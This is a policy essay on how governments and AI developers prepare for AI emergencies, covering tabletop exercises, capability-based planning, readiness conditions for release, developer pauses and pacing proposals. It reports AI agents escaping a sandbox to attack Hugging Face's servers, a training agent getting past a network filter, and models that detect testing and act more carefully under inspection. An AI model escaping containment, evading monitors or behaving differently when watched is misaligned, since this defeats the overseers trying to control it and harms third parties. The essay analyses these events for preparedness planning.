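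Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats in the four exercises, and researchers filled the other 33. One session consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the 12 players in another were junior analysts. Many players concluded that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but that conclusion follows largely from the scenario, in which the agents have already spread worldwide. The exercises are better evidence of what decision-makers would want to know than of which responses would work.

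Exercises for officials in Europe simulated a less extreme crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

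Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no independent way to judge the model's risks, so they had to rely on the developer's account. They also didn't know how exposed their infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. Acting against a company they had funded would have meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset.

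A plan can remove some of these delays. With a threshold agreed in advance, officials would at least not have to invent one during the crisis. Acting against a national champion would still be politically damaging, but that could matter less if a law gave the first decision to an independent official.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country with human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials who expect to have to act quickly therefore have good reason to agree beforehand on a faster procedure that keeps the checks they want.

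### Capability-based planning

Governments usually plan by ranking risks by likelihood and impact, then preparing for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) objects that nobody can estimate the likelihood of most AI emergencies. Britain's classified National Security Risk Assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead. Capability-based planning, which defence planners have long used, instead identifies what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises.

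In their pilot, published in August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues collected 28 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting many versions of the same story, they varied three yes-or-no features within each kind. Loss-of-control scenarios, for example, differ in whether a few actors or many have access to the system, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself.

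They then defined 65 government capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". Every capability meets every scenario in a large grid. Suppose an unreleased model has copied itself to rented cloud computers, and the capability is cutting off those computers. A rater would answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and give two scores from 1 to 3:

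- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability? Here it clearly does.
- Deployable: could a competent government do it in time without having prepared? Probably not, if the cloud company refuses to cooperate.
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?
- Effectiveness: would it make a negligible difference, or change the course of the crisis?
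- Externalities: would it cost only money and effort, or seriously harm other people?

Planners can then apply different rules to the same grid. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective, and not severely harmful. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which the capability would change the outcome.

Coordination is useful in almost every scenario but rarely stops a crisis on its own. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model in use.

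#### Twelve out of 13

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues rated. They conclude that a single gap could make the whole response fail, and that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing".

If they are right, the capabilities have to be very reliable. Suppose a response needs 12 capabilities, each works 90% of the time, and failures are independent. All 12 would work only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). For the response to succeed 90% of the time, each capability would have to work more than 99% of the time.

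However, the evidence is thin. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and its own members did the rating. Twelve is also the maximum for any scenario, not the average. If the team started with the capabilities that seemed most important, many of the remaining 52 may rarely be necessary. Mengesha and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration of the method and say they aren't strongly committed to the results.

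The claim that a partial set may be worth nothing also seems too strong. Hugging Face could not attribute the attack or control OpenAI's agents, and outside help with both would have been better, but it still ended the attack on its own servers.

The comparison between kinds of crisis is more believable because it matches what governments have practised. The team estimated how often a scenario called for a capability that a competent government couldn't improvise. The estimates were 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Governments already have health agencies and cyber response teams, but none has had to deal with a full loss of control.

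### Plans in China, Britain and the United States

| | China | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do national plans name AI incidents? | Yes, since February 2025 | The risk assessment treats AI mainly as something that worsens other risks | Not in the National Preparedness Report as of 2024; the 2025 AI Action Plan covers AI in incident response |
| Who leads? | The State Council heads the emergency system; the lead agency for AI is unclear | The Cabinet Office and a lead department for each risk; nobody owns AI capability planning across departments | Unsettled; the Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy |
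| Have officials rehearsed? | Unclear | They tested the general capabilities assessment in 2026 | Some agencies have held AI exercises, but there is no settled national plan to rehearse |

China has gone furthest in naming AI as a possible source of emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Guidelines from September 2025 sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what companies should do before, during and after an emergency.

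Being on the list doesn't mean China is ready, though. The guidelines are mostly for companies that provide AI services, and Zhang and colleagues consider China's mechanisms for AI emergency preparedness underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous capability.

Britain distinguishes acute risks, which are likely to become emergencies, from chronic ones, which build up gradually. In 2023 the UK Government cited AI and climate change as chronic risks that can make acute ones worse. The government added seven risks to its public risk register in July 2026, including several cyber threats. Defence Online (2026) reports that the update describes AI as accelerating cyberattacks.

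This classification works reasonably well for an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, because the existing plans for cyberattacks would apply, but badly for an AI system that escapes its developer's control, which might not fit any existing plan. Britain could add one to its National Capabilities Assessment, which covers 23 kinds of response. In 2026, the government had a team look for weaknesses in the assessment for the first time. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, no institution is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

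A committee of the UK Parliament found "a distinct lack of clarity" over which departments are responsible for which parts of national security. In April 2026 a minister said independent experts would scrutinise preparations for the most significant acute risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026). If AI isn't among those risks, the experts may not examine who would handle an AI emergency.

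The gap in American emergency planning is older. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) noted that the National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI risks. It called for a dedicated emergency unit, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI threats, regular drills, and a clear division of responsibilities. The government has rehearsed parts of a response. In June 2024 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, held a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 experts from government and industry. But the number of agencies involved in the Fable affair two years later suggests that responsibilities are still not clearly divided.

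All three countries could start by naming a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis. This would cost little and require no new technology, and it would give each agency time before a crisis to find out whom to call at each developer and cloud company.

### Preparing for the wrong crisis

A detailed plan can fail if the real crisis differs from the one it was written for. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Britain also rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in 2016, when more than 950 people took part in a three-day simulation called Exercise Cygnus. The exercise showed that the country wasn't adequately prepared for a severe pandemic, but many of its recommendations still hadn't been fully carried out when COVID-19 arrived.

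Governments planning for AI emergencies could easily make a similar mistake. After the Hugging Face breach, a government might prepare for agents that escape from a test and attack another company. The next emergency might instead involve an open-weight model, with no developer to call, or an agent that manipulates people without breaking into a computer.

Governments should prepare capabilities that are useful in many crises. Britain has moved in this direction since the pandemic. The UK Government told the COVID-19 inquiry that it has a general framework for any catastrophic risk, and internal plans that divide the work on each specific risk between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. For international crises, Chatham House recommends drafting commitments in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly. It also recommends using existing channels between technical experts,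 which helped during the WannaCry attacks.

This answers only part of the objection, because some capabilities are useful only in particular emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026), which followed an exercise on AI-assisted biological weapons, lists better biological surveillance among the proposed capabilities. Such surveillance could save many lives in an epidemic but would not help stop an AI agent running on rented servers. A general plan may also be too vague to use. An instruction to "contain the system" is little use if nobody knows which engineers can do it or whether the law lets a minister order them to.

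A sensible plan combines general arrangements, such as a lead agency and a contact who can be reached at night, with specific preparations for a few very different scenarios. When the US government drew up 15 scenarios for national planning in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The government kept using these scenarios long after the threats had changed. AI scenarios could be out of date within a year, so officials should revise them whenever a new model does something they assumed was impossible when planning.

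## Readiness as a condition of release

If officials revise their plans only after a new model has surprised them, people may use the model for months before anyone has a plan for it. A stricter rule would bar anyone from releasing a frontier system, or perhaps even training one, until the means of controlling it exist.

### Thresholds, safety cases and readiness conditions

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability, and in August 2026 the company found early evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level.

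A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of using a system in a particular way is acceptable. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

A readiness condition concerns what the developer and the state can do if the safety case turns out to be wrong. For a model that can break into well-defended networks, the developer might argue in its safety case that a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and that monitoring catches most of the rest. The readiness condition might require the developer to show, in an unannounced drill at three in the morning, that it can cut off an attacker within ten minutes and reach the national cyber agency. The agency would have to show that someone there can order a shutdown.

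Readiness conditions are attractive mainly because inspectors can run this drill without understanding the model, which matters given how often models recognise when they are being tested. But a dangerous model is still dangerous even if its developer can switch it off quickly, so readiness can't replace the safety case.

### The argument for waiting

The case for a readiness condition has four premises:

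1. Developers' safety cases will sometimes be wrong.
2. When one is wrong, people can prevent much of the harm if they notice the problem and stop the system in time.
3. They can't build the means to do this during the emergency.
4. Waiting until the means exist costs less than the harm it prevents.

Therefore nobody should release a frontier system before those means exist.

The events of July are good evidence for the first premise, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and Anthropic had audited its models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that even safeguards that are about 99% reliable are unlikely to contain every failure in such complex systems.

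The second premise fails for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. A rule that requires the ability to stop a system would therefore ban the release of any open-weight model above the threshold, whether or not the rule's supporters want that. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic says it has never advocated such a ban. Anyone who doesn't want one needs a weaker condition for open models, such as first giving defenders a few months with a comparable hosted model.

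The third premise is partly true. Officials improvised a shutdown in June within about a day, but protection against the most capable spies takes years to build.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Let *C* be the cost of the delay, *p* the chance that the safety case is badly wrong, *H* the resulting harm, and *r* the share of that harm that readiness would prevent. Waiting is worthwhile if

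*C* < *p* × *r* × *H*

Suppose a delay costs $2 billion, *p* is 1% and *r* is one half. Waiting then pays only if the harm would exceed $400 billion. That is a lot, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A shutdown procedure also works for later models, so if ten similar models benefit from one delay, the break-even harm falls to $40 billion per failure. But if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay may prevent almost no harm.

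Readiness shouldn't be a condition only of release, because the Hugging Face attack came largely from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. It makes more sense to require secure weights and a sealed network before training; monitoring and a tested way to revoke an agent's keys before internal use; and government contacts and access controls before release.

### Nuclear plants and aircraft

American nuclear law contains almost exactly this kind of condition. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made emergency planning a requirement for a full-power licence. The NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that people can and will take adequate protective measures in an emergency. The plans cover evacuation and shelter within about ten miles of the plant, and food and water within about 50. The operator and local authorities must also practise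 together before the plant runs at full power.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, shows how this can go wrong. The plant was nearly finished when Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely. The county and the state refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant's owner wrote a plan that relied on its own employees, but a New York court held that the company had no authority to do police work such as directing traffic.

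In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could approve an owner's emergency plan without local cooperation, reasoning that officials would help in a real emergency whatever they said beforehand. It licensed Shoreham in April 1989. By then the owner had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar to be dismantled. The plant had cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had a similar dispute with neighbouring Massachusetts, but the NRC licensed it under the new rule in 1990 and it still runs.

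A readiness condition gives a veto to everyone whose cooperation it requires, whatever their motives. Suffolk County may have been right about evacuation, since Long Island is narrow and has few ways off, but it may also have wanted to stop a plant it disliked. Because the dispute came after the owner had spent billions, the regulator was under pressure to weaken the condition. Before paying for a training run, an AI developer would do better to settle who has to agree.

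The comparison fails in several ways. A reactor without fuel is harmless, but a model can attack someone while its developer is still testing it. A ten-mile zone has identifiable authorities, but a hosted model can have users in most countries. If each of those countries had Suffolk County's veto, developers could release almost nothing. If only the United States had one, every other country would depend on American preparations. Finally, blocking a model's release could give a rival developer the lead in a race, a risk that closing Shoreham didn't carry.

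In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

Aircraft certification includes a readiness condition. Manufacturers have to argue that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, which amounts to a safety case. Makers of larger airliners also have to show that everyone could get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. The test has a clear pass mark and covers the case where the safety argument has already failed. In the Airbus A380's test in 2006, 873 people got out in 78 seconds.

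Certification can still miss a fatal flaw. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the review to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash, and airlines complied. A regulator could similarly order a hosted model taken out of service, but it could not withdraw copies that users had already downloaded.

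Financial Express also notes that engineers test aircraft against known standards, while a model can gain new abilities as its developer scales it up. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also behave more carefully when it is being inspected. Even Amodei thinks the comparison with aircraft may soon be out of date, because the most powerful systems could come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material.

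David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, mocked Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is true, but few of them have products that change as quickly as AI.

### What developers have promised

Leading developers have adopted "if-then commitments", which state that if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it continues. Mengesha credits these policies with clear triggers and named decision-makers, but finds that they focus on prevention. For example, they have no explicit response to a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself.

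Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their planned responses to a common set of scenarios. Companies with good plans could get access to public computing or government contracts, and a company that ignored its own trigger could forfeit a bond. This would bring if-then commitments much closer to readiness conditions. Nobody has tried it, and companies would have a reason to choose triggers they expect never to reach.

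Competition can also weaken the commitments. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a promise that applies only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, since a company that is barely ahead may achieve little by stopping alone. But if two developers are level and both follow this rule, neither has to pause, even though both are most tempted to cut corners in a close race.

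OpenAI has put more emphasis on safety cases. In September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, stopping training if a model recognises that it is being tested more often than a set limit, and pausing automatically after serious alarms. They don't cover the use of a finished model. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

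By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. The company's own advisory group may review the decisions and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs approval from somebody outside the company.

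### Pauses and withheld models

Developers have also stopped work without any law requiring it.

| Developer and date | What it stopped | What had to improve first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Security of test environments, monitoring, evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Training, tests and other use of its most capable models with tools | Safeguards, until the company was confident in them |
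| OpenAI, from September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model's compliance with the company's safety standards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Security, alignment and detection of misuse |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. OpenAI also gave up a planned launch because GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

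Anthropic used its delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

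In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but in November it delayed its next model even though no incident forced it to. A company without such a promise won't necessarily race ahead, but a government can't plan around a delay that it learns of from a blog post.

In every case, the developer also decided when it had done enough. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and three weeks later an agent in a training run got past a network filter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, had told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

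Not all competitors slowed down, either. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when OpenAI was already holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,200 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development across the industry. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they want these mechanisms to be ready and aren't calling for a slowdown now.

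Amodei went further in September, calling for developers to immediately slow down how fast they improve their models. His first essay on pacing gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He argues that a pause would have helped little in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about these dangers from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce them. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, continues with common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with global coordination. He warns that some agreements between companies would need government support because of legal obstacles. Competition law, for instance, generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

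Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's November agreements fall short of that pledge. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but expected companies to withhold new capabilities rather than slow their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

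On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with a "speed limit". A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait, with an exception for safety research.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait in Anthropic's rule absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in Amodei's proposed law, add up to about 12 to 18 months. The law could therefore provide roughly the year Amodei hopes for, but Anthropic's rule can't. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while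 they wait.

Others think a slowdown is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

#### What to measure

Any shared limit needs a common metric. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Perplexity depends less on the amount of computing than older metrics do, which is useful because developers keep learning to do more with the same chips.

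But Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity captures only the first big stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. The published data also include a GPT-6.2 and a later internal model, which suggests that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra didn't stop OpenAI from working on other models.

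### Rivals who don't wait

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Every developer might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by continuing if it expects the others to continue. A law can solve this problem within a country by requiring every developer there to wait.

A readiness condition can't bind foreign rivals. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the condition really delayed each generation of models by 60 to 90 days and China didn't slow down, a six-month lead would disappear after two or three generations. He therefore combines pacing with export controls on chips and measures against copying. An agreement with China would be a better solution, but the United States and China have so far agreed only on steps such as a channel for reporting incidents.

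This objection is strong against long delays but much weaker against the readiness measures themselves, many of which take no time away from research. A government can name a lead agency and practise a shutdown while a model is still training. Being able to stop a domestic model is also useful even when there are foreign rivals, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

### Sudden jumps and the few with access

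Holding models back could make their eventual release more disruptive, as The Economist's editorial in Mint warned. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, it grows about 19% during a 30-day review, about 68% in 90 days and eightfold in a year. A short review would therefore add little disruption compared with withholding several generations of models, which would add a lot.

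Staged release reduces the jump further. The NRC lets a new plant run at up to 5% of full power before the emergency plans for its surroundings are approved, because an accident at low power would be less dangerous. A developer could likewise start with a few vetted users and expand access as it passes each drill.

During that time, however, the vetted users and the developer have abilities that nobody else has. A withheld model can still be used inside the company, and if Musk is right about what companies will do, their most powerful systems will be available mainly to their own staff. The state could gain even more. In *Locked Down*, Leicht fears that officials could use the most advanced AI to control everyone else's access to AI, which would make the arrangement hard to reverse. He wants to divide the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress,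 and between government and outside organisations.

That would help guard against abuse by officials, but it doesn't limit what a developer does with its own model. A fairer condition would also restrict the developer's internal use and include independent defenders and researchers in the first stage of release.

The companies that write the rules may also benefit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that only the big developers can afford the lawyers such rules require, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the controllers. Applying the strictest conditions only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but not those trying to catch up with the leaders.

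### A standard nobody can meet

Officials can always ask whether someone might still jailbreak a model or steal its weights. Leicht points out that developers usually have to answer with probabilities, for example by saying that jailbreaks will be rare, and that no intelligence official finds this satisfying. In June officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. A government that required such safeguards before every release would in effect ban frontier models.

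The remedy is to set the pass mark in advance, as aviation does with its 90-second limit for evacuating an aircraft. A rule could require a developer to stop every running copy of a model within 15 minutes in each of three unannounced drills. Some developers would fail, but they would know what to fix. The Economist sensibly suggests that elected leaders decide how much risk to accept, and that technical bodies under government supervision judge whether a model meets the standard.

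A time limit would guard against another Shoreham. Suppose a developer has passed all its tests but the government hasn't named a lead agency or trained anyone to give the order. Making the developer wait would let officials block a model by doing nothing, but if the model is released automatically, the public bears the risk of the government's failure to prepare. A reasonable compromise would permit a limited release after, say, 60 days and require officials to justify any further delay in public and before a judge. That compromise isn't available for open-weight models, because even a limited release of the weights may be permanent.
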